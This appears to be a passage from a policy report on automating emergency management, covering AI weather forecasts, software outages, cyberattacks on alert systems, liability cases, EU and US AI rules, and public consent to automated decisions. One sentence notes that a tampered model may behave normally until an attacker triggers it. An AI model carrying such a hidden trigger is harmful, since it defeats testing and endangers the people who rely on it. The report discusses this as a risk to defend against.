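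Those AI models each gave a single forecast and were trained to predict the average of the possible outcomes. If there is a 90% chance that tomorrow's high will be 36 degrees and a 10% chance that it will be 42, such a model predicts 36.6, even if its estimate of the odds is exactly right. An emergency manager needs to know about the 10% chance, because it may be enough to justify the cost of opening cool shelters. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) found that once researchers recalibrated single forecasts like these, the AI ones often contained more information about extremes than the physics-based one.

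Newer AI systems produce an ensemble of possible outcomes, which makes the comparison fairer. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) counted how often record heat in 2022 exceeded every forecast in the ensemble.

| Ensemble | Records missed, judged by a global weather analysis | Records missed, judged by weather stations |
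|---|---|---|
| Physics-based | 39–45% | 62–63% |
| Two AI systems | 9–21% | 50–52% |
| Physics-based, after a common statistical correction | 9–16% | Not reported |

The AI systems clearly did better than the uncorrected physics-based ensemble. Correcting the ensemble brought it level with them on this measure, but also made it predict records about 40% too often. The station figures matter more to a city, and by those figures even the AI systems missed half the records. This is partly because each forecast covers a square roughly 25 kilometres across, while a thermometer measures one spot.

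A second test had more mixed results. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, found that four AI ensembles scored 18% to 34% better than the physics-based ensemble on record heat two days ahead. But Google's WeatherNext 2 mostly improved on false alarms, and about 99% of its gain came from occasions when no record fell. This seems to conflict with Wessel and colleagues' result for the same system. The two teams judged the forecasts against different reference data, and Van Velthoven and colleagues show that this choice alone can reverse a ranking. On record wind, three of the AI systems did better than the physics-based ensemble and the fourth did 29% worse.

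AI forecasts of tropical cyclones are also better for some variables than others. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found that Google's system predicted storm positions better than the physics-based ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms they scored in 2025. But it underestimated the strongest winds, while the physics-based ensemble was within 10% on average. A city could reasonably base its heat plan on an AI ensemble now. The decision to close a storm surge barrier depends on wind strength, so barrier operators should keep a physics-based forecast as well.

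### One faulty update, many emergency services

A fault in widely used software can stop many unrelated services at once, whereas a model's error affects only the decisions that use the model. On 19 July 2024, the American security company CrowdStrike sent an update to Windows computers that ran its software. The update supplied 21 fields of data where the software expected 20, according to CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024). This caused the software to read memory it should not have, and the computers crashed.

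CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then it had crashed more than eight million devices, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. Authorities in roughly half the US states received reports of problems with dispatch computers at emergency call centres. The Congressional Research Service's *CrowdStrike IT Outage* (2024) describes how the effects varied. In Phoenix and Portland, calls still came through and staff wrote down the details by hand. In Middletown, Ohio, 911 calls did not arrive, and the police published other phone numbers.

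During the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, New Hampshire's 911 call-takers could see calls coming in from about 1 a.m. but could not answer them, the state's 911 director said in Communications Daily's *Global IT Outage Affected 911 Systems, Broadcasters, Nielsen* (2024). They called 49 people back using the numbers on their screens. CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty update, but this did not restart computers that had already crashed, so two hours later, at 3:30 a.m., the state switched to a backup process. Some states took up to a week to recover fully, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Monitoring and Support During the CrowdStrike Falcon Outage*.

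A second call centre is a much weaker safeguard if it runs the same software. Suppose each of two centres is down 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, both are down 0.01% of the time. If a fifth of each centre's downtime comes from a fault they share, both are down about 0.2% of the time, or 20 times as much. Shared causes complicate the reliability figures for the Maeslant barrier in the same way.

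Releasing an update in stages limits this kind of harm. If CrowdStrike had first updated 1% of those eight million devices and waited, it would have crashed about 80,000. A CrowdStrike executive told Congress that the company had since adopted gradual rollouts. A call centre with 20 desks can also update four of them first, if its supplier allows it.

### The outages of November 2026

Unrelated failures that happen close together can look like one shared fault. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft's email and office services, the US air traffic network, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency (NSA). The US government said there was no sign that the outages were linked or that attackers had caused them (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*).

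The air traffic failure on 13 November delayed more than 10,000 flights, according to *Legacy tech issue led to FAA's nationwide ground stop* (Konkel, 2026). The FAA blamed a surge of data from two sites (Halldale Group, *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop*, 2026). Sources told CBS News that a network update had caused a reboot and a crash (*FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights*, 2026). Both accounts could be true if the update caused the surge.

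Several of the organisations blamed an update or maintenance for their trouble. Microsoft traced part of its outage to a hidden defect in a network fix that it had started installing in the summer. Officials found no common cause, but changing working software seems to be a common risk. A city can reduce that risk by postponing routine updates to its emergency systems when forecasters expect a storm.

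### Attacks on emergency systems

Attackers can also set off an emergency system when nothing is wrong. Shortly before midnight on 7 April 2017, someone triggered all 156 emergency sirens in Dallas, Texas. They sounded on and off for about an hour and a half, until staff shut down the whole system. The city's 911 centre received about 4,400 calls by 3 a.m., and some callers waited as long as six minutes. Anyone with a real emergency had to queue behind people asking about the sirens. Dallas also could not have used the sirens to warn of a tornado until staff restored the system.

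An attack on one supplier can disable emergency alerts in many cities at once. In November 2025, criminals attacked CodeRED, the alert service that Kerr County had used during its flood four months earlier, and towns and counties across the United States lost it at the same time. Its owner rebuilt the service from a backup made in March, so residents who had signed up since then were probably no longer registered.

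On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

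Installing security fixes quickly is good practice, but it can cause outages. The US director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, blamed the NSA's outage on fixes for flaws that AI had helped to find in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. The agency mentioned only routine maintenance. A city has to weigh the risk of being attacked while it delays a fix against the risk that the fix breaks something. Testing the fix on a few machines for some hours is usually a sensible compromise, but even that may take too long if attackers are already using the flaw.

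Unlike most accidental faults, an attack can also be timed to coincide with a storm, so an estimate based on past breakdowns will understate the danger. Sharma and Pursiainen add that a tampered model may work normally until the attacker activates the change, so good test results don't prove that it is safe.

### Neighbourhoods missing from the models

Some places get poor predictions even when no system has broken down. In *FEMA said these Savannah neighborhoods were not flooding. Residents knew otherwise*, Lawrence (2026) reported that Federal Emergency Management Agency models had missed chronic flooding in parts of Savannah, Georgia. The city asked the affected communities for data to help solve long-standing drainage problems. Federal flood maps deal mainly with rivers and the sea, so they can easily miss streets that flood because the drains are too small.

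Missing measurements cause a similar problem. Yang and colleagues note that the Texas flood of July 2025 developed on an unmonitored stream branch. Their model's accuracy score falls from 0.73 in humid river basins to 0.34 in the driest ones. A district without a gauge gets a worse forecast and has no record to check it against.

A model's average detection rate can hide poor performance in districts with little data. If a model catches 95% of floods in districts with good data, where 80% of residents live, and 70% in the rest, its population-weighted average is 90%. Yet a flood is six times as likely to be missed in the districts with poorer data. A city should therefore ask for results by district and treat a district with no data as unknown rather than safe.

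Residents' reports can fill some of the gaps, as in Savannah, but their coverage is also uneven. People who have complained for years without result may have stopped reporting. Records of where crews have pumped out streets, or a few cheap water sensors in districts where residents rarely complain, would help correct for the missing reports.

### People under the same stresses

Human organisations also face events outside their experience. On the night of the Ahr flood, the district authority waited until after 11 p.m. to tell people within 50 metres of the river to leave. Hours later, 12 residents of a home for disabled people drowned in Sinzig, near the river's mouth, well outside that strip. A 50-metre limit might have been enough in the floods that officials remembered. Their warning in effect had the same flaw as the Swiss network, because both relied on the largest flood resembling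 earlier ones.

Staff also lose their communications. More than three-quarters of US emergency call centres had an outage in the year before a February 2024 survey, according to The Hospitalist's *US 911 System Is Nearing Its Own Emergency*. A company that sells emergency technology helped run the survey and had an interest in the result, but such outages do happen. In April 2024 workers putting up a light pole cut a fibre line, and 911 outages affected millions of people in four states.

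People's main advantage is that they can sometimes improvise a substitute. New Hampshire's call-takers could see incoming calls but not answer them, so they rang people back within minutes, before they knew what had gone wrong. Software could do the same only if somebody had planned for that fault. But people still need something to work with, and Middletown's staff could not ring back callers whose calls never reached them.

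### Designing the fallback

The best fallback is often a default that is safe without any decision. When the FAA lost its network, aircraft on the ground stayed there, which delayed passengers but kept them out of danger. A drainage pump, however, must keep working by default. Its central controller can send it a signal every minute. If the signals stop, a float switch beside the pump takes over and runs it whenever the water is high.

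The float switch is cruder than the controller but depends on far fewer components. Suppose remote control needs a gauge, a network, a server and an operator, and their failures are independent. If each is available 99% of the time, remote control works 96% of the time. If a storm reduces each to 90%, that falls to 66%.

Warning systems have no safe default when they fail, because residents take silence to mean they are safe. If a gauge stops transmitting while the river is rising, the software should treat the missing reading as a sign of danger and page the duty officer at once.

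Independent sensors also protect against wrong readings. If three instruments are each wrong 1% of the time and the system follows any two that agree, it will follow a wrong reading at most about once in 3,400 cases. This works only if the instruments fail separately. Three gauges on one bridge can wash away together, so a city would do better with one gauge there, another upstream and a camera with its own power supply.

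Manual operation needs enough people as well as paper forms. If ten call-takers at an emergency call centre each handle 20 calls an hour with a computer but only 12 by hand, the centre needs 17 people to keep up when the computers fail. Its plan should state where the other seven will come from, including at night. All 17 need to practise working by hand, since people lose skills they don't use.

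Finally, a city can limit how much any one system controls. Dallas could have divided its sirens into zones that needed separate commands, so that one intrusion would not set off all 156. A backup call centre can use different security software from the main one, or install the same updates a day later. But every extra system needs maintenance, and a small town with two poorly maintained systems may be easier to attack than one with a single good system. It might do better to share a backup centre with a neighbour that uses different equipment.

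A city that runs a machine-learning flood model alongside a physics-based one can call in a crew if either predicts a flood, because a false alarm at that stage does little harm. Before ordering an evacuation, it may want both models to agree, or an experienced forecaster to judge between them.

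## Law, responsibility and public consent

If a forecaster takes too long to choose between two flood models, or a floodgate closes when it should have stayed open, people who lose their homes may go to court. They can sue the company that built an automated system or the authority that uses it, but not the system itself, which has no money or legal standing. Prosecutors can sometimes charge an official who ignored the system's warning.

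### Harm from acting and harm from waiting

In English law, it is much easier to sue a public body for making a danger worse than for failing to help. A fire officer in Hampshire ordered a burning building's sprinklers turned off, and in 1997 the Court of Appeal held the fire authority liable for the extra damage. In cases it decided at the same time, the court held that a fire brigade owes property owners no duty even to answer their calls.

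If a city must compensate people for floods it causes but not for those it fails to prevent, it has a reason to leave a useful machine switched off. Suppose an automatic gate would prevent ten floods over its lifetime and cause one. Using it would spare residents nine floods overall, but the city would owe compensation for one flood instead of none. Voters may punish a city for doing nothing, but usually only after a disaster.

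However, a public body can sometimes be liable for failing to act. In 2000 the same court held an ambulance service liable for a long delay after it had accepted a call, because the patient could have gone to hospital another way. A city that installs automatic flood alerts and later switches them off without telling anyone could face a similar argument, since residents may have stopped watching the river themselves.

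Under Italian and Spanish criminal law, a person with a legal duty to prevent a harm can be guilty of causing it by doing nothing. This allows a judge to investigate Valencia's former officials over a late alert. But prosecutors must show that earlier action would have saved particular people, which is usually harder than showing that operating a floodgate flooded a street.

American law can discourage officials from publishing fixed triggers for action. People generally can't sue the federal government over an official's policy judgement, but the Supreme Court held in 1988 that this protection does not apply when a rule prescribes exactly what the official must do. An agency that commits to act at a stated river level may therefore be easier to sue than one that promises only to use its judgement. Many states have similar rules for their cities.

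An organisation can't easily avoid responsibility for its software's mistakes. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a discount, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Public bodies often have more legal protection than airlines, but a city whose chatbot wrongly told residents they were safe could hardly rely on the argument that the chatbot was responsible.

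EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt rules that let people harmed by defective software claim against its maker without proving negligence. But if a floodgate closed at the water level the city had chosen, the maker could argue that its software had worked correctly.

### The Wivenhoe Dam class action

Wivenhoe Dam stores drinking water for Brisbane, Australia, and also holds back floods. The two purposes conflict because stored water takes up room needed for floodwater. In January 2011 the dam's engineers at first limited releases, partly to keep low rural bridges open. As the rain continued, they had to release far more to protect the dam, and thousands of properties downstream flooded.

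More than 6,500 people and businesses joined a class action against Seqwater, the dam's owner; SunWater, another state-owned water company; and the state of Queensland. They argued that the engineers should have used rain forecasts to release more water earlier. In November 2019 a judge in New South Wales agreed and found that the engineers had not followed the dam's flood manual. The court later assigned 50% of the liability to Seqwater, 30% to SunWater and 20% to the state.

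SunWater and the state settled for 440 million Australian dollars. Seqwater appealed and won in September 2021. The appeal judges compared the engineers' conduct with competent professional practice and held that departing from the manual did not by itself prove negligence.

The difference between acting and waiting mattered little in this case, because holding water back and releasing it late were parts of one operation. The same applies to anyone who controls a dam, a gate or a power switch. The legal protection for inaction therefore helps an official who fails to send a warning more than it helps one who runs a machine.

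Much of the argument was about how far the manual required the engineers to act on forecast rain rather than rain that had already fallen. If a computer had run the dam, somebody would have had to settle this before the flood. That is an advantage of automation, but it also moves the legal risk to whoever writes the rule. If the computer had released water early for a storm that missed, it would have cut off the bridges and wasted drinking water, and its designers could not have cited an emergency in their defence.

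A public inquiry questioned whether the engineers had only worked out afterwards which of the manual's strategies they had been following. It referred three of the engineers to the state's misconduct watchdog, which cleared them in 2012. Investigators could have settled the question much sooner with a record made at the time.

### The L'Aquila prosecutions

An earthquake killed 309 people in and around the Italian city of L'Aquila on 6 April 2009, after months of small tremors. Six days earlier, a government commission on major risks had met there to discuss the tremors. Before the meeting, Bernardo De Bernardinis, deputy head of the national civil protection department, told a television interviewer that the situation was favourable and agreed that people could relax with a glass of wine.

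In October 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. The prosecution argued that they had reassured people who would otherwise have followed the local custom of leaving home after a strong tremor. Many people outside Italy wrongly thought the court had punished the defendants for failing to predict an earthquake, which nobody can do.

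An appeal court acquitted the six scientists in November 2014. It upheld De Bernardinis's conviction over some of the deaths but cut his sentence to two years, and Italy's highest court confirmed both rulings a year later. De Bernardinis, the only person whose conviction was upheld, had told the public there was little to worry about. Saying nothing would have been legally safer for him, but it might not have served residents any better than an honest statement that the risk had risen slightly and old stone houses were dangerous.

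Officials may have concluded that too much warning is safer than too little. In January 2013, three months after the first verdict, authorities in the Garfagnana area of Tuscany warned of a possible earthquake following a moderate tremor. Thousands of people spent the night outdoors, but no large earthquake came. This one case doesn't prove that the authorities issued the warning because they feared prosecution, but prosecuting officials only for failures to warn gives them a reason to set their warning thresholds too low.

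### What the EU AI Act covers

After a disaster, courts decide who was responsible, while the EU's AI Act sets requirements beforehand. It classes certain uses of AI as high-risk, including evaluating emergency calls, dispatching or prioritising emergency services, and triaging emergency patients. Suppliers and users of AI for these purposes have extra duties.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how to apply these categories. A system's purpose determines its class, so a supplier can't avoid the rules just by adding a person who makes the final decision. The table gives some of the draft's examples.

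| System | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Flags life-threatening calls in a queue for a human call-taker | Yes |
| Transcribes calls and picks out keywords | No |
| Forecasts floods or wildfires in general | No |
| Forecasts a wildfire and clearly recommends where to send staff | Yes |
| Prepares risk data that analysts and a commander must assess before placing crews | Exempt, as a preparatory task |
| Adjusts traffic lights to the traffic | Yes, if the operator is a designated critical entity |
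| Finds grid anomalies to support decisions on load or shutdown | Yes, on the same condition |
| Warns a grid control room of likely outages, as one precaution among several | No |

Copenhagen's cardiac arrest alerts would almost certainly be high-risk under this reading. The AI that screens crash reports in New Orleans would be harder to classify if it operated in Europe. Under the draft, spotting duplicate university applications counts as a narrow procedural task, and a supplier could argue that spotting duplicate emergency calls does too. But a wrong match on an emergency line can delay an ambulance, so the exemption would be hard to justify.

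For infrastructure, the high-risk category covers AI used as a safety component in road traffic, digital infrastructure or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Under the draft, this part of the category applies only to operators that a national government has designated as critical. The same software could therefore be high-risk at a large utility but not at a small one.

Flood defence is not among the listed sectors. The draft's nearest example, a system that links water levels to the control of locks, appears under road traffic. The two grid examples in the table are hard to tell apart, since a control room might use either warning to decide whether to cut load. The final guidelines may change because the draft came out before the EU amended the definition of a safety component in July 2026. *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), a summary by the law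 firm White & Case, says the amendment makes it clearer that software which only assists users or improves performance doesn't automatically count as a safety component.

Language-model agents usually meet the Act's definition of AI, but Gardhouse and colleagues point out that they aren't necessarily high-risk. An agent that drafts a health department's outbreak plan would probably fall outside the Act's list of high-risk uses, but one that chose which caller got the next ambulance would be covered.

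### Whether a barrier controller counts as AI

A controller that only compares a water level with a fixed threshold almost certainly isn't AI under the EU AI Act. The Act's definition requires a system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", and its introductory text excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. Rotterdam's barrier computer follows such a rule when it closes the barrier, even though nobody has to approve the closure.

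Some systems of handwritten rules still count as AI. The 2026 amendments list types of AI for the bodies that certify products, including expert systems and systems based on search and optimisation. A program that combines hundreds of rules to diagnose a fault may therefore count as AI. A reservoir controller that searches for the best series of releases is a borderline case, because earlier Commission guidance excludes some established optimisation methods. If a learned model supplied the forecast for Rotterdam's fixed rule, that model would be AI, but the rule's comparison of the forecast with the threshold would not.

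The Act can therefore regulate software that only advises a call-taker and leave out a computer that closes a major waterway by itself. This is partly reasonable, because engineers can inspect a fixed rule, and Dutch law separately limits how often the barrier may fail to close. But a city shouldn't treat the Act as a complete list of its dangerous machines, because the faults at IJmuiden and in Britain's 2019 power cuts happened without AI.

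### Human oversight and the new dates

High-risk systems must allow effective human oversight while they are in use. Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, supervisors must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop it in a safe state, and remain aware of automation bias.

Article 14 requires human oversight suited to a system's risks, autonomy and setting. A person does not generally have to approve each action, so the power to veto or take over could be enough. Separate confirmation by two people is required only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, with some exceptions. A stop button does not always put a system in a safe state, since it is unsafe for a drainage pump to stop during a storm.

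*Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that the Act puts too much of the duty to prevent automation bias on suppliers, although the bias also depends on where and how people use a system. The duty to make people aware of the bias is also hard to enforce. Even if a supplier puts a warning in the manual, operators need enough time to check an alert, and only the city can give them that time.

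These duties are not yet in force. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them shortly before they were due to start in August 2026.

| Systems | Date |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, including emergency calls and critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
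| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

Systems on the market before the rules take effect are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, but systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The exemption also covers later copies of the same model, so a city could buy an unchanged call-sorting system in 2028 and run it for two more years without the required safeguards. The city can avoid this by requiring the safeguards in the contract now.

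### Rules in the United States

The United States has no single law like the AI Act. The main rules for federal agencies are in a memorandum the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. The memorandum's examples include safety-critical functions in dams, emergency services, power grids and traffic control, so it names flood infrastructure more directly than the EU's list does.

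Agencies had a year to test such systems, assess their effects, train operators and provide human oversight. They must stop using any that don't comply, although a senior official in each agency can waive a requirement. The memorandum excludes systems that only follow rules people have defined, so a simple gate controller falls outside both the US and European rules. The memorandum applies to the National Weather Service but not to a county's 911 centre.

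Cities therefore depend mainly on state law, which varies widely. A 2025 Texas law applies to local governments as well as state agencies and calls for ethical standards and risk assessments for AI that controls important decisions about access to public services. These rules would probably cover software that decides who gets an ambulance. Montana requires human review of some government AI decisions that affect people's rights. It also requires a risk-management policy for critical infrastructure controlled by AI.

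An inventory of automated systems is of little use if agencies can decide for themselves whether their software belongs on it. California requires its technology department to list the high-risk automated systems that state agencies use. In 2025 the department reported that there were none, though the news organisation CalMatters pointed to state software that scored prisoners' risk of reoffending and flagged benefit claims as possible fraud.

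In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that it considers too burdensome. The order also proposed a national law that would override many of them but leave states free to regulate their own governments' purchase and use of AI. Under that proposal, a state could still set conditions for a city's flood or dispatch software.

### Who should keep control

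Legal compliance doesn't settle whether residents should want a machine to decide. Federico Cugurullo, who studies AI in cities at Trinity College Dublin, argues in The Conversation that autonomy is zero-sum, so residents lose control over their city as AI gains it. He objects to people's political decisions to hand over that control, including in areas such as policing where the choices are moral ones. He doesn't think AI is escaping human control.

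The objection that automation takes control away from the public is strong for systems like China's health codes, which left people unable to find out why they couldn't enter a building. It is weaker for a storm surge barrier. Residents of Rotterdam would not vote on each closure if officials ran the barrier by hand, and they can challenge a published threshold more easily than an official's private judgement. They do lose control if only the supplier understands the system or can change it.

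In *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance*, Goldsmith and Yang (2026) argue that officials can have more freedom without becoming less accountable. They say AI redistributes discretion among front-line staff, managers and the people who design systems. Under what they call "accountable discretion", staff get better information and more room to use their judgement, while digital records let others review what they did. In an interview with Harvard Kennedy School, Goldsmith gives the example of a traffic engineer who checks crash data and changes a crossing signal at once instead of waiting months for a new procedure.

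This would suit Kerr County, where a dispatcher needed a supervisor's approval to send an alert. The county could let dispatchers send alerts without approval once the river reaches a set level, and review each alert the next day. But the paper is mainly conceptual, and its method works best when there are many similar decisions to compare. A supervisor can spot an inspector who fines one neighbourhood more than others, but can't find a pattern in a city's only evacuation in 20 years. Goldsmith also warns against letting review turn into surveillance, which could make staff afraid to use their new freedom.

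Others argue that people respond too slowly. Scotti di Uccio writes in *AI and Human-Machine Teaming in Civil Emergencies* that disasters now escalate at "machine speed" and that AI has to close the gap between a crisis and the human response. He runs a security and defence engineering firm, so he has an interest in this conclusion. He is right about power grids, and right that much of the delay comes from gathering and understanding information. In Valencia, though, a simple alarm and a clear rule about who could send the alert would have saved more time than faster analysis. He also wants emergency managers to keep final authority, but they can't exercise it in the two seconds before a grid starts to shed load.

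Andy Burnham, the UK prime minister, called on 30 November 2026 for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek an agreement covering human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents. Burnham was mainly concerned about AI that improves itself without human direction, so it would be unfair to read his speech as an objection to automatic flood gates. But if "control" meant that humans had to approve every action, the agreement would rule out protections that power grids have relied on for decades. A workable agreement would have to accept that people also control a machine when they set its limits and can withdraw its authority.

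### Consent given in advance

One reply to Cugurullo is that residents can consent to a machine's decisions beforehand, through thresholds and priorities that their representatives debate and publish. This gives residents more time to think than any official will have during the emergency. But the published thresholds also need to be explained, because few people know what a river level of 4.2 metres would mean for them.

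A city can show residents what a proposed rule for automatic flood alerts would mean by applying it to past records. Suppose the river has passed the proposed alert level 12 times in 20 years and flooded homes four of those times. Residents should then expect an alert about every 20 months, with two in three not followed by a flood. They can decide whether they would accept that, and the city can show them how many floods a higher level would have missed.

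A majority can't really consent on behalf of the people it chooses to flood. If a gate diverts water onto farms, causing 4 million euros of damage but sparing the city 40 million, the city can pay the farmers in full and still be 36 million better off. It should agree the payments in advance, so that the farmers don't spend years in court as Brisbane's residents did. Compensation can't replace a life, so the city also needs a way to make sure nobody is in the water's path.

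Public consent to automated decisions goes out of date as people move in, the sea rises or a supplier changes the software. A council could make every rule that lets a system act automatically expire after five years unless it votes to renew the rule. It should also state the conditions each rule was meant for, such as the range of river flows used in testing, and return the decision to an official if conditions fall outside them and there is time for the official to decide.

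A learned controller is harder to approve this way because it may have no single threshold to publish. The city can publish the harms the controller tries to reduce, the weight it gives to each and the limits it can't exceed. Residents still couldn't predict what it would do in a particular storm. Their consent would therefore be weaker than consent to a fixed rule, which is a reason to keep the limits narrow.

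### Contracts, records and reviews

Goldsmith worries that governments treat AI mainly as something to buy, when they need to reorganise the work around it. He is right, but the contract also matters, because careless terms can make later oversight impossible. The city should secure the right to test the system on past emergencies in the city, see the system's records, refuse or delay updates, publish the test results, and take its data to another supplier. Without these rights, an official may have to answer for a decision that only the supplier can explain.

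For each decision, an automated emergency system should record the measurements it had, the software version, the rule it applied and what it did. It should also record what people did, including when someone delayed an action, vetoed it or failed to answer. These entries would make inaction as visible as action, which would weaken the incentive to leave a machine switched off. An outside body should hold a copy of the records that the city can't alter.

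The AI Act requires users of high-risk systems to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months. That is far too short for a major disaster, since the first judgment in the Wivenhoe case came nearly nine years after the flood. A city should keep the records of any serious emergency until the inquiries and lawsuits are over.

Reviews should cover the times the machine did nothing as well as the times it acted. Staff will learn to raise the threshold if the city examines only its false alarms, and to lower it if the city examines only its disasters. After each severe storm, an independent reviewer could compare what the machine did, what officials did and what the published rule required.

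Officials are more likely to adopt clear triggers if the law protects them when they follow one in good faith. But protecting only officials who follow a trigger would encourage them to follow it even when they can see it is about to cause harm. The law should therefore also protect an official who departs from a trigger and records a reasonable explanation at the time.

In aviation, accident investigators look for causes, and courts deal with liability separately. A city could do the same, so that staff can admit a mistake before it happens again. Families who have lost someone may not accept an inquiry that holds nobody responsible, so prosecutors would still need the power to act on gross negligence.
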